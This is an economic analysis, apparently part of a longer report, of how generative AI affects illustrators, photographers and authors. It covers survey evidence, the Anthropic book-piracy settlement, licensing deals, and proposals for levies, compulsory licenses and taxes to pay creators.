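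Suppose 2,000 illustrators see such a link and a quarter of them have lost work to AI. If 40% of those 500 respond but only 16% of the other 1,500 do, 200 of the 440 respondents will have lost work. The survey would then show 45% when the true share is 25%.

The overall figure also depends on the makeup of the sample. Among respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalized group, 60% had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others. About four in ten respondents must have placed themselves in such a group for the overall figure to be 46%. If the true proportion among illustrators were two in ten, the overall figure would be about 41%.

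The rise from 32% to 46% is better evidence than either number alone if similar people answered each time. They may not have, because the report also drew on a 2025 survey of 5,000 people, and the 32% may come from that much larger group. Also, as reported, the question was whether illustrators had ever lost work this way, so the share saying yes would tend to rise even if clients were replacing no more illustrators each year than before.

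In January 2024, 26% of illustrators told the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, that they had lost work to AI, according to Theatre Full Stop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators*. In Japan, The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that about 12% of manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers had lost income to AI over the past year. The Japanese survey asked about income in a single year and covered more occupations, so its lower figure doesn't show that AI has hurt Japanese illustrators less.

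The association warns against blaming AI for everything. Illustrators also face a weak economy and years of shrinking creative budgets. Many British illustrators have probably lost some work to AI, but no one knows how many, or how much of the fall in their income is due to AI.

### Illustrators who use AI

Some people have used AI to produce far more pictures. On Pixiv, 23,145 newcomers who mainly posted AI illustrations uploaded an average of 15 posts a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. The newcomers uploaded about 690,000 posts in six months. Few of those who benefited were established artists. Among established artists, those who were newer to the site, uploaded more often and made more original work were more likely to switch to AI.

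These figures leave out illustrators who use AI for only part of a picture. Gallup finds that artists use it mainly in the early stages, for example to try out ideas. Kim and colleagues speculate that this help explains why the less active half of illustrators uploaded 7% more. They can't check this, because artists don't have to say where a sketch came from.

Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that US job postings for creative professionals rose over six months, and that more of them mentioned AI skills. But Adobe sells AI tools, and job postings are weak evidence about freelance commissions. Makridis, in *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, suggests that artists may have to work more hours before their pay changes. A client who can generate ten versions of a picture in a minute may expect an illustrator to offer more versions too.

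### Paying extra for human work

Some illustrators may earn more because their work is visibly human. AI Central's *The Market for Imperfection* reports that some illustrators and their agencies did very well in 2025, and that work with visible brushstrokes sells for more. These claims come from conversations with agents and artists, who gain if buyers believe them, and no study cited in this report measures the price difference.

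Pixiv offers a rough test of whether viewers prefer human work, because they can see which pictures are labeled as AI. In the first months after upload, established artists' AI illustrations received about 63 bookmarks a month and their other illustrations about 75. But most of the others dated from before the launch, when illustrations generally attracted more bookmarks. Viewers seem to have had at most a mild preference for human work, though bookmarks are free and may not reflect preferences for work people pay for, such as book covers.

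Some buyers care whether art is made with AI. The publisher Tor withdrew the cover of a novel by Ilona Andrews after confirming that the art involved generative AI, according to Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026). Both the author's and the artist's contracts had banned it. Two artists had raised concerns on Instagram. Andrews now plans to ask for the project files of every commissioned painting.

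The case also shows why a premium is hard to earn. Suppose a publisher would pay $1,000 for a cover it knew a person had painted and $100 for a generated one. If it expects one in five covers sold as human-made to be generated, such a cover is worth $820 to it on average. Honest illustrators lose the other $180 unless they can prove how they work. Project files help, but they take time to prepare and check. Makridis similarly argues that reliable proof of origin becomes economically important if audiences value human work.

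### How the gains and losses divide

As with articles, a client who generates a picture instead of commissioning one saves most of the fee. A client who pays an illustrator less to redraw a generated image saves less, but gets a final version drawn by a person.

Pixiv's interests differ from those of its artists. If an artist's subscription sales on the site fall by 10,000 yen a month, the artist loses 9,000 yen and Pixiv loses 1,000. Two extra premium members would more than make up Pixiv's share. If AI pictures attract enough viewers, Pixiv could therefore gain while its artists lose. The pictures could also drive viewers away, and Pixiv restricted mass uploads in May 2023, which suggests it saw some risk in them. Kim and colleagues have no figures for Pixiv's revenue.

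Viewers got many more pictures. A rough calculation from the study's figures gives about 40,000 fewer posts a month by established illustrators and about 115,000 AI posts by newcomers. Whether viewers are better off depends on how much they would have liked the drawings that artists never posted.

Only about 2% of Pixiv's illustrators count as commercial in the study, so for most of the others a loss of attention would not show up in income records. Kim and colleagues treat bookmarks and kind comments as rewards in themselves and as a step toward later sales. An illustrator who gets a third fewer of them may have lost part of the reason for drawing, and perhaps a future living, without losing any money yet.

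## What creators have been paid for training data

Most people whose work trained an AI model have received nothing for it. Developers gathered much of their early training data by scraping, which means using software to copy what is on public websites. The OECD's *From scraping to ethical sharing* (2026) describes CommonCrawl and LAION-5B, two widely used datasets that came from scraping, often without consent or payment. CommonCrawl holds web pages, and LAION-5B lists more than five billion captioned pictures.

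Some creators have received money for training data through lawsuits, licensing deals and funds run by stock image agencies. The largest sum came from a lawsuit about books.

### The authors' case against Anthropic

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books without permission. According to Judge William Alsup's order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate collections in 2021 and 2022, mainly Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror.

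In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to find books by other means. Turvey wrote to major publishers about licenses but let the talks lapse. Anthropic instead spent many millions of dollars buying millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, Judge Alsup ruled separately on each thing Anthropic had done.

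| What Anthropic did | Alsup's ruling |
|---|---|
| Copied books to train Claude's models | Fair use |
| Bought printed books and scanned them | Fair use |
| Kept pirated books in a permanent library | Not fair use |

Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" because the models learned statistical relationships between words in order to write new text. Scanning only replaced a paper copy Anthropic owned with a digital one. The pirated library was different because Anthropic kept the books indefinitely, including some it had decided not to train on. The authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books, so Alsup did not rule on that.

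Under this ruling, a developer can lawfully train on a book for the price of a used copy plus scanning, which Anthropic's spending suggests is a few dollars. Authors earn no royalty on second-hand sales. The option of buying a used copy limits what a developer will pay for a license, just as the illustrator available at $60 limited what the single developer could charge in the earlier example.

### From $1.5 billion to a check

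The ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over piracy. Alsup had allowed the three authors to bring a class action on behalf of everyone who held rights in the eligible books. For works registered in time, US courts can award between $750 and $150,000 each without proof of financial loss, with the highest sums reserved for willful copying. Damages for the 482,460 books that eventually qualified could therefore have ranged from about $362 million to $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per eligible book. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls this the largest known settlement of a US copyright case.

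Only a small fraction of the books Anthropic downloaded were eligible for the settlement. Each needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, an ASIN. It also had to have been registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Some authors missed out because their publishers had never registered their books. Macmillan has offered to pay its authors what they lost this way, according to the Authors Guild's guide *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*.

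Rights holders in the Anthropic settlement claimed 440,490 books, or 91.3% of those eligible. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* gave an initial estimate of about $2,932 per book, assuming the lawyers received the $187.5 million they requested. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín awarded them a little over $101 million, which raises the estimate by almost $200.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
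| Settlement | $1,500 million |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101 million |
| Other costs, as the lawyers requested | −$21 million |
| Left for rights holders | $1,378 million |
| Divided by 440,490 books | about $3,130 per book, before interest |

Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, and the administrator scheduled the first payments for the week of November 23. These are $2,203.56 per book, about 70% of a total of around $3,150. That share matches the $1.05 billion that Anthropic had to pay into the settlement by September. The remaining $450 million is due within 30 days of the company's stock market listing, which took place in mid-November. Books whose claimants disagree about the split will be paid later, and a court-appointed neutral official can settle those disputes, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. Two law firms that received none of the attorney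 fees have appealed, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. Some authors and publishers left the class and are still suing Anthropic separately.

The payment goes to whoever holds the rights, often a publisher as well as an author. For trade and university press books, the author and publisher split it evenly unless one of them asks for a different split. Textbooks have no default split, so the division depends on each book's contract.

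| Author's position | Author's approximate share |
|---|---|
| Self-published, or has taken back the rights | $3,150 |
| Sole author with a publisher, even split | $1,575 |
| One of two co-authors with a publisher, even split | $790 |
| Signed away all rights and earns no royalties | $0 |

Academics who contribute a chapter to an edited book are often in the last row. *The Anthropic Settlement* (2025), from Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that supports authors who want their work to reach a wide public, predicted that large academic publishers would receive substantial payments because pirate libraries hold so many scholarly books. If publishers took half of the payment for every claimed book, authors would get about $690 million of the $1.5 billion. Self-published books raise that figure, and academic contracts lower it.

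### Why the settlement set no price for training

The class action covered only piracy claims. Anthropic's payment releases it from liability for what it did with the LibGen and PiLiMi files, but gives it no license for future training. The payment is the same for every book, regardless of how well it sold or whether Anthropic trained a model on it.

The sum per book also depended on how many people filed claims. Eleven days before the deadline, rights holders had claimed only 264,809 books. Had claims stopped there, each book would have earned about $4,876. The $3,000 is what Anthropic paid to avoid a trial over piracy, divided by the number of books claimed, so it doesn't measure the books' value to Claude.

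A developer that bought its books would owe nothing under Alsup's reasoning, and Anthropic's lawyers stressed after the approval that the fair use ruling still stands. But other judges don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling, and this one binds only the three authors who sued, because the class was never part of the dispute over training. Authors Alliance doubted that an appeals court would accept Alsup's separation of downloading from training, but the settlement means that no appeals court will review the question in this case.

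### What other courts have decided about training

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, but on the much narrower ground that the authors had offered too little evidence that Meta's model harmed sales of their books. Chhabria wrote that a flood of generated works could damage the market for the originals, and that in many circumstances training without permission would be illegal. The fall in sales of human-made stock images is the sort of evidence that would support this argument, but authors or photographers who sue would still have to show harm to the market for their own work.

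In February 2025, a Delaware court rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defense for using Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing legal search tool. Ross appealed. The tool was not generative, so the ruling is only a partial guide to cases about chatbots.

In November 2025, a London court ruled on Getty's case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, but did not decide whether training needs permission. Getty had dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that Stable Diffusion was an unlawful copy of Getty's pictures, but the judge disagreed because the model does not store them. Getty won only on a small number of generated images that bore its trademarks as watermarks. It obtained permission to appeal and has a separate lawsuit in the United States.

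A week later, a Munich court took nearly the opposite view of what a model contains, finding that OpenAI's model had memorized song lyrics and that this counted as copying. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce.

Reuters counted dozens of such cases in July 2026. As long as the law is uncertain, a license is worth something even to a developer that thinks it doesn't need one. If the developer sees a one-in-five chance that a court will make it pay $3,000 for a book, it should be willing to pay up to $600 now to remove the risk.

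### Licensing deals

The sums below cover more than training, because licenses also give developers clean files, new articles as they appear, and the right to quote or display text in a chatbot's answers. They come from company statements and press reports in 2024 and 2025.

| Seller and buyer | Reported sum | What reached the people who made the work |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products | No published share |
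| The New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | $20–25 million a year | No published share |
| Wiley and unnamed developers, 2024 | $44 million | Royalties under existing contracts |
| HarperCollins and an AI developer, reportedly Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years | $2,500 per book |

The HarperCollins deal is the clearest case of individual authors being paid a known amount. The publisher asked authors for permission to include selected older nonfiction books, and those who agreed each received $2,500, half of the $5,000. That is about $830 a year for the life of the license. An author whose book also qualified for the Anthropic settlement would get more from HarperCollins's voluntary license, even though the settlement covers wrongdoing.

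Staff journalists have a weaker claim to licensing income, because in the United States their employer usually owns the copyright in what they write. A newspaper can spend the money on reporters' salaries or use it to pay down debt. The French newspaper Le Monde has agreed to pass a quarter of such income to its journalists, but few data deals mention any share for contributors.

Academic authors usually have a contract with their publisher, but it doesn't necessarily let them decide whether their work is sold to AI companies. When Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, announced in 2024 that it was selling AI companies access to its content, many scholars learned of it from the news. Informa expected more than $75 million from such agreements that year. Taylor & Francis said it would pay authors the royalties specified in their contracts. The publisher must first divide the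 income among thousands of titles, and an author typically receives a small percentage of one title's share.

Record companies sued first and licensed afterward. In late 2025 Universal Music settled with the AI music service Udio, and Warner Music settled with Udio and its rival Suno. The companies promised musicians that they could choose whether to take part in the new licensed services, but did not publish what they had received or how they would share it.

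### Funds that stock agencies run

Shutterstock set up its Contributor Fund in 2022, when it expanded its partnership with OpenAI. The agency sells datasets to developers and pays contributors a share of each contract, based on how much of their work the datasets include. Contributors can opt out of future datasets.

The fund's total is a poor guide to what anyone earns from it. Bloomberg reported that Shutterstock took in $104 million from AI licensing in 2023. Its library then held more than 700 million images, so the average would have been less than 15 cents per image even if the agency had passed on every dollar, and it keeps part of the money. At that rate, a photographer with 2,000 pictures would have earned under $300.

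Adobe bases its Firefly bonus on how many approved images a contributor has on Adobe Stock and how often customers have licensed them. Past sales may have little to do with what Firefly learned from each image. Adobe decides how much to set aside for the bonus, and contributors can't negotiate the amount.

Adobe has also paid people to make new training data. Bloomberg reported that in 2024 the company offered contributors $120 for a set of more than 100 short video clips of people doing everyday things such as walking or showing emotion. The pay averaged about $2.62 per minute of footage. These contributors know the price and purpose before filming, unlike people whose old photographs end up in a dataset. A contributor who spent eight hours making the clips would earn $15 an hour before costs.

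### Why one work earns little

Suppose a developer sets aside $1 billion a year for the people whose work trained its model, and shares it out by length. The model learned from 10 trillion tokens, which is in line with the "trillions of word fragments" that Alsup's order describes. A 100,000-word novel contains about 130,000 tokens, so its author would get:

$1,000,000,000 × 130,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000,000 = $13 a year.

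A 1,000-word article would earn 13 cents. If the same $1 billion were split evenly across five billion pictures, each picture would earn its owner 20 cents, and an illustrator with 500 drawings online would get $100.

Equal shares pay most creators more than they could get by bargaining alone. A developer negotiating with one author will compare its model with and without that author's book, and the two are practically identical. Alsup found that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books by spending more on things such as staff writers and computing power. Books as a group were worth at least as much as that extra spending would have cost, but no single book was.

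The gap between these two values can be large. Suppose each doubling of the number of books adds $50 million to what a model is worth to its developer, starting from a single book. With 500,000 books, the collection is worth about $950 million, an average of $1,900 per book. But the last book adds only about $144, because it increases the collection by a tiny fraction. If every author bargains separately and settles for that amount, the developer pays $72 million for something worth $950 million. Authors who bargained together, and could credibly threaten to withhold all the books at once, might get much more.

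This helps explain who has received substantial sums. News Corp and the large academic publishers control enough material that a developer would notice its absence. So do record companies, which own most of the best-known recordings. A freelance illustrator has no such leverage. Some individual works do give their owners leverage, such as the only good text in a small language or a rare archive with information found nowhere else. The next section covers whether governments should require payment, or tax developers and share the proceeds.

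### How photographers reacted when their pictures became training data

A single picture may be worth almost nothing to a developer, but its maker can still care what happens to it. In 2020 Unsplash, a large site where photographers share pictures for free, released a dataset of 25,000 images for training commercial AI. Christian Peukert, Alexander Staub and three colleagues compared photographers whose work was included with photographers whose work was not. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release. The results below come from *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary by Esade, the university where Staub works.

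Photographers whose work was in the dataset uploaded about 40% fewer new images afterward than the others and were more likely to leave the site. Professionals cut back more than amateurs, and the drop was larger for people with more pictures in the dataset. The gap widened after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion came out and many more people learned what such data was for.

The affected photographers were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service whose terms keep pictures out of AI training. Lost interest in photography doesn't easily explain that. They did not post significantly more on Instagram, so they seem to have withheld pictures rather than moved them there, though the researchers may have missed moves to other sites.

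The photographers had been giving their pictures away on Unsplash, so the dataset cost them no sales there. Both groups also faced the same competition from image generators, and the difference between them was the use of their work as training data. The study therefore complements the one on Pixiv, where competition explained the lost attention better than fear of training did. The Unsplash comparison could still understate the reaction, because photographers outside the dataset may have cut back too, expecting to be in the next one. The researchers did not ask anyone for their reasons.

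Money may not be every creator's main concern. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 designers, writers and programmers and found that consent, credit and compensation are less straightforward protections for creative workers than the public debate suggests. They also cite research showing that creators will give up some pay to have their name attached to their work. Neither a payment of 15 cents per picture nor a $3,000 check that arrives four years after the copying would address concerns about consent or credit.

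The photographers' withdrawal also reduced the variety of pictures available to everyone. The researchers estimate that, over three years, the release made new images on Unsplash about 4% less varied and 2.5% more repetitive. These changes are modest, but the dataset contained only 25,000 pictures. A developer has little reason to pay any one photographer to keep uploading, since one person's absence makes no difference to its model. If enough photographers stop, later models will have less new material to learn from, and competing developers will share that loss whether or not they paid anyone.

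## Proposals to pay creators from AI revenue

Because individual creators have little bargaining power, governments, campaigners and one AI company have proposed collective payment schemes funded by AI developers. The four main designs differ in who sets the price and whether creators can refuse.

| Design | Who pays | Who receives | Can creators refuse? | Example and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
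| License by consent | Developers that want the work | Owners who agree to license it | Yes | European Parliament resolution, March 2026; not binding |
| Compulsory license | Every developer that trains on protected work | Owners who register | No | Indian government working paper, December 2025; not law |
| Levy on AI services | Companies that sell access to AI models in the EU | Creators and cultural institutions, through a fund | Only by keeping work off the open web | Proposals from Mistral and Open Future, 2026; the EU is still consulting |
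| Tax on AI profits or shares | Large AI companies | The government, which decides how to spend it | Does not apply | US Senate bill; not passed as of July 2026 |

### Licenses by consent

EU law lets developers copy works from the open web to train models unless the owner has opted out, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, for a resolution asking for stronger rules. Under *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), owners would decide whether to license their work and at what price. Developers would have to list every protected work they had used. If a list was incomplete, courts would presume that the developer had used the work in dispute unless the developer could prove otherwise.

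Members of the Parliament also want voluntary collective licenses in each sector, under which a collecting society negotiates for many owners at once and divides the fee among them. Members asked the European Commission to look into immediate payment for work that developers have already used. They opposed letting a developer buy the right to train on everything for one flat fee.

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, has not committed itself to any of this. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), it said it would explore measures to make licensing easier but did not promise a law on payment. It is also reviewing the 2019 directive that created the opt-out, and it asked for comments on AI and copyright until November 3, according to the Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*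 (2026). On December 1, members of the European Parliament, apparently in committee given how few voted, recommended putting human creativity first in the EU's planned AI strategy for culture. The recommendation passed by 21 votes with three abstentions, according to Schlinger's *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten* (2026).

According to *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing*, by the European think tank Open Future, the Parliament stated its goal without explaining how owners would regain their bargaining power. That power depends largely on how many owners join a group. In the earlier example of 500,000 books, each doubling of the number of books added $50 million to a model's value. The table shows the most a developer would pay to stop a group of owners from withholding their books.

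| Who refuses together | What the developer would lose | Per book withheld |
|---|---|---|
| One author | $144 | $144 |
| Owners of half the books | $50 million | $200 |
| Owners of 90% of the books | $166 million | about $370 |
| All owners | $950 million | $1,900 |

A society that represents half of the owners has barely more leverage per book than a single author, because the developer can train on the other half. Voluntary licensing pays well only if nearly all owners join and are willing to refuse a deal.

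Payment schemes also need a rule for dividing the money. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) describes one approach, which is to pay by volume, as Shutterstock's fund does. This is cheap to run, but it rewards people for uploading large numbers of AI images unless the agency can detect them.

Another proposal is to pay creators according to how much their work influenced the model's output. One method, Data Shapley, trains the model on different combinations of contributors' work and averages how much each contributor adds. Ten contributors have 1,024 possible combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Chaimanowong therefore considers the method practical only for a few large data owners. Researchers have found faster approximations but disagree about their accuracy for large models.

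### Compulsory licenses

A compulsory license prevents copyright owners from holding out for higher payments, but it also takes away their right to refuse. In December 2025, India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed one in a working paper titled "One Nation One License One Payment". Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and would pay royalties linked to their revenue. A new central body, CRCAT, would collect the royalties, and owners would have to register their works to be paid. Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) calls the proposal probably the most comprehensive attempt by a government so far.

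The committee behind the paper rejected both free training, which large technology companies wanted, and voluntary licensing, which creators wanted, according to *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk. One committee member, the technology industry association Nasscom, dissented and recommended free training with an opt-out. The plan is still a proposal, and India's Copyright Act of 1957 still applies, according to Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India*.

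Requiring registration could exclude many of the people the plan is meant to help, as it excluded some authors from the Anthropic settlement. An illustrator with hundreds of drawings online may not bother to register them to earn a few dollars a year.

An economic study for the European Parliament (2025) supports this design. It compared policies mainly by their effect on consumers, and compulsory licensing did best under most of the assumptions it tested. A regulator would set the royalty high enough to keep people creating new work, which future models also need. Voluntary licensing did worse because finding and paying each owner is expensive and opt-outs may leave too little data. The members who voted for the 2026 resolution nevertheless defended the right to refuse.

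Lawyers have also raised an objection under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which allows countries to make exceptions to an author's rights only in certain special cases. A license that covers almost every work a developer could train on may not qualify as one, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*. The article distinguishes such a license from mandatory collective management, where authors must act through a collecting society but the society can still refuse a developer.

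### A levy on AI services

Under a levy, companies that sell AI pay into a fund, so nobody has to trace which works trained which model. In March 2026 the French developer Mistral proposed a levy of 1.0–1.5% of revenue from AI models in Europe, AFP reported. Foreign companies would pay it on their sales there. The fund would invest in new creative work and support cultural industries, and developers would be protected from lawsuits over training on material from the open web.

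Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe* that American and Chinese companies train under permissive copyright rules while European ones face a fragmented legal system. Mistral has its own reasons to want legal protection, as the French news site Mediapart had accused it the month before of training on copyrighted books, including "Harry Potter". Mistral said it respects opt-outs, but that copies of popular books are so common online that they are hard to exclude completely. Mistral presented the levy as a starting point for discussion, according to European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content*.

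A more detailed version appeared on November 10 in Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026). Open Future consulted Mistral and the image-generator company Black Forest Labs, among others, but says the proposal is its own. Any company selling access to a model trained on public content would pay a percentage of its EU revenue, wherever it trained the model. Copyright owners would lose their right to opt out of training, but they could still put work behind a paywall and license it. They would also keep their rights when AI services look up their work to answer a question. Research and free open-source models would be exempt until someone sold access to them.

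Under Open Future's proposal, most of the money would go to creators and other rights owners through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. Open Future has not proposed a rate or said how large these shares should be. *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the Commission from Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind widely used free licenses, supports a levy for a general fund but would give individual creators no right to payment.

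At Mistral's rate of 1–1.5%, a levy would raise €100–150 million from every €10 billion of AI revenue in the EU. According to the European Parliament, about 8 million people work in culture and the creative industries. If they shared the money equally, each would get €12.50 to €18.75 a year. If they instead shared 30% of the revenue, as creators do in the model discussed below, each would get €375. A 1.5% levy would need $100 billion in revenue to raise the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay for pirated books.

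A small levy can still pay for grants or new commissions, as Mistral suggests, because a fund doesn't have to divide its money equally. A grant of €10,000 helps one illustrator far more than €15 each would help several hundred. But someone must decide who gets the grants, and a person whose work trained the models may get nothing.

### Why a tax may not change how developers get data

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to redistribute gains, and to pay for oversight. A tax on profits can redistribute gains and pay for oversight without discouraging harm. Developers that scrape data for free would pay the same rate as developers that buy it, so the tax would give them little reason to start paying for data.

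Suppose a developer would make $1 billion in profit using free data. A license for the same data costs $100 million and adds nothing to sales. Under a 30% profit tax, the developer is still $70 million better off without the license. The government could offer developers that pay creators a credit against their tax bill. A credit of $80 million would make buying the license more profitable than using the data for free.

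| Policy and choice | Developer keeps | Government gets | Creators get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% tax, no license | $700 million | $300 million | $0 |
| 30% tax, license | $630 million | $270 million | $100 million |
| 30% tax with $80 million credit, license | $710 million | $190 million | $100 million |

In this example, the credit gets creators paid, but the government collects $110 million less than it would if the developer had used free data, and that loss is larger than the amount creators receive. Faivre and Cen also point out that a credit based on how much a developer pays would encourage a few large licensing deals, while one based on how many people it pays would encourage many small payments.

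Governments could instead tax something closer to the use of creative work, such as the number of human-made samples in the training data. That would give developers a reason to use less creative work or, with suitable exemptions, to pay for it. The tax would require reliable records of what went into each model. Profits are easier to measure because tax authorities already audit them.

A profit tax also raises nothing from a company that makes a loss, as OpenAI probably still did by Epoch AI's estimate. And if a country buys its AI from abroad, as in Athey and Scott Morton's model, it may be unable to tax much of the profit. The proposed European levies avoid both problems by charging a share of local revenue.

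Some U.S. politicians want the public to share directly in AI companies' growth. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would start a public investment fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in stock. The public's stake would grow if the companies' shares rose in value, even if the companies had yet to make a profit. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an AI Horizon Fund, financed by technology companies, to support workers, infrastructure and environmental protection. Neither plan would pay creators for training data.

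Tax money can reach people whom payments for data would miss. The subtitler who lost most of their fee to post-editing may own no rights in the subtitles, and a copywriter's clients often own the copy. A retraining program or income support could help both. But Faivre and Cen note that the government can spend the money on other things unless the law earmarks it.

### How payment can reduce creators' sales

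In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) model a platform that sells creators' work alongside pictures from its own AI, as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do. In their mathematical model, paying creators for training data can lead the platform to sell less of their work, even if the AI is no better or cheaper than before.

In the model, two creators of unequal quality work in different styles. Buyers' tastes are spread evenly along a line of length 1, with the weaker creator at one end and the stronger at the other. A buyer's gain from a creator's picture is its quality minus both its price and the distance between the buyer's taste and the creator's style. AI pictures match every taste exactly, so nothing is subtracted for distance.

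The figures below apply the paper's formulas to one set of numbers. The weaker creator's quality is 0.4 and the stronger creator's is 0.8. The AI's quality would be zero without their work, and training on both gives it the average, 0.6. Creators receive 30% of the revenue from their own sales. Staying on the platform costs each of them 0.02 times their quality, which is 0.008 for the weaker creator. A creator who leaves takes their training data with them. The platform sets one price for both creators' work and another for AI pictures.

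Suppose first that the platform pays nothing for data. It charges 0.60 for an AI picture, its full value to a buyer, and keeps all of it, but it keeps only 70% of the price of a creator's picture. It would therefore like to raise the price of creators' work until most buyers switched to AI, but the weaker creator might then leave.

At a price P, the weaker creator sells to the buyers within a distance of 0.4 − P and earns 0.3 × P × (0.4 − P). The creator stays only if this is at least 0.008, so the highest price that keeps them is about 0.315. If they left, the AI would lose quality and no longer match every taste, and the platform's profit would fall from 0.384 to at most 0.112.

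Suppose the platform also gives the creators 30% of its AI revenue, split equally, and lets them opt out of training. The weaker creator earns 0.081 from this share, ten times what it costs them to stay, so the platform no longer needs to protect their sales. The platform now keeps 70% of every sale, whether the picture is a creator's or AI-generated, so it gains from selling a creator's picture only if it can charge more than 0.60. The weaker creator's work is worth at most 0.40 to any buyer, so it stops selling. The stronger creator's work sells at 0.70 to the 10% of buyers whose tastes are closest to it.

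| | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | 0.30 | 0.315 | 0.70 |
| Price of AI pictures | – | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Buyers choosing the weaker creator | 10% | 8.5% | 0% |
| Buyers choosing the stronger creator | 50% | 48.5% | 10% |
| Buyers choosing AI | – | 43% | 90% |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | 0.001 | 0 | 0.073 |
| Stronger creator's income after costs | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.086 |
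| Platform's profit | 0.126 | 0.384 | 0.427 |
| Buyers' consumer surplus | 0.130 | 0.121 | 0.005 |
| Total gain | 0.286 | 0.535 | 0.591 |

When the two creators are paid, they lose most of their sales, but both end up better off. Buyers bear most of the cost, losing 0.116. They either pay more than twice as much for the stronger creator's work or switch to AI pictures, which are priced so high that buyers gain nothing from them. Total value still rises because AI pictures suit many buyers' tastes better than the creators' work does.

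With these numbers, the platform earns more by paying, so it would do so without a law. A requirement to pay changes the outcome only if creators' cost of staying on the platform falls below about 0.012 times their quality. At 0.01, the platform would make 0.436 without paying and 0.427 if it had to pay. According to Chaimanowong, an earlier version of the paper found that the platform's profit was highest without payment. This part of the result therefore depends on how the researchers set up the model.

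The effect is stronger when the AI is better. If the AI had a quality of 0.2 before training on the creators' work, its pictures would be worth 0.8 and the platform would charge that much. With payment, neither creator would sell anything, each would receive 0.12 for data, and buyers would gain nothing. Without payment, creators' prices and sales would stay as they were, and the platform would get the whole benefit of the improvement.

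### What the result depends on

The result relies on creators being able to withdraw their data. Luo and colleagues note that if the platform could keep using old pictures forever, a creator's departure would matter less. The platform would then have less reason to protect the creator's sales, even if it paid them nothing. Most writers and illustrators are closer to this position. Anthropic can train on a book it has already scanned whether or not the author keeps publishing. Paying these writers and illustrators would hardly reduce their sales, because nothing was protecting those sales before.

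The result also relies on one platform setting the prices of both human and AI work. OpenAI can't raise an illustrator's fee to send clients to its image generator, and freelancers on Upwork set their own rates. The result is most relevant to stock agencies that sell both human-made and AI-generated pictures, but even their customers can turn to another company's generator. In the model, outside AI is worth nothing to buyers, so the platform can charge the full value of its own.

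The result is less sensitive to some other assumptions. AI pictures may take effort to get right, but with the numbers above, the weaker creator sells again only if that effort lowers an AI picture's value to buyers by more than about 0.48, or four-fifths. Dividing the AI revenue according to quality instead of equally would cut the weaker creator's income after costs from 0.073 to 0.046 and raise the stronger creator's from 0.086 to 0.113, but it wouldn't change what buyers choose.

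A platform can also pay for new work instead of existing data, which has a different effect in Chaimanowong's model. Creators in the model can make a picture by hand at some cost or take a random one from an AI for free. The AI makes too many pictures of some kinds and too few of others, similar to Goldberg and Lam's finding that AI images cluster in a narrow range. The more pictures of a kind there are relative to demand, the less each one earns. For example, a picture might earn half the usual amount if its kind is four times too common, and double if its kind is four times too rare.

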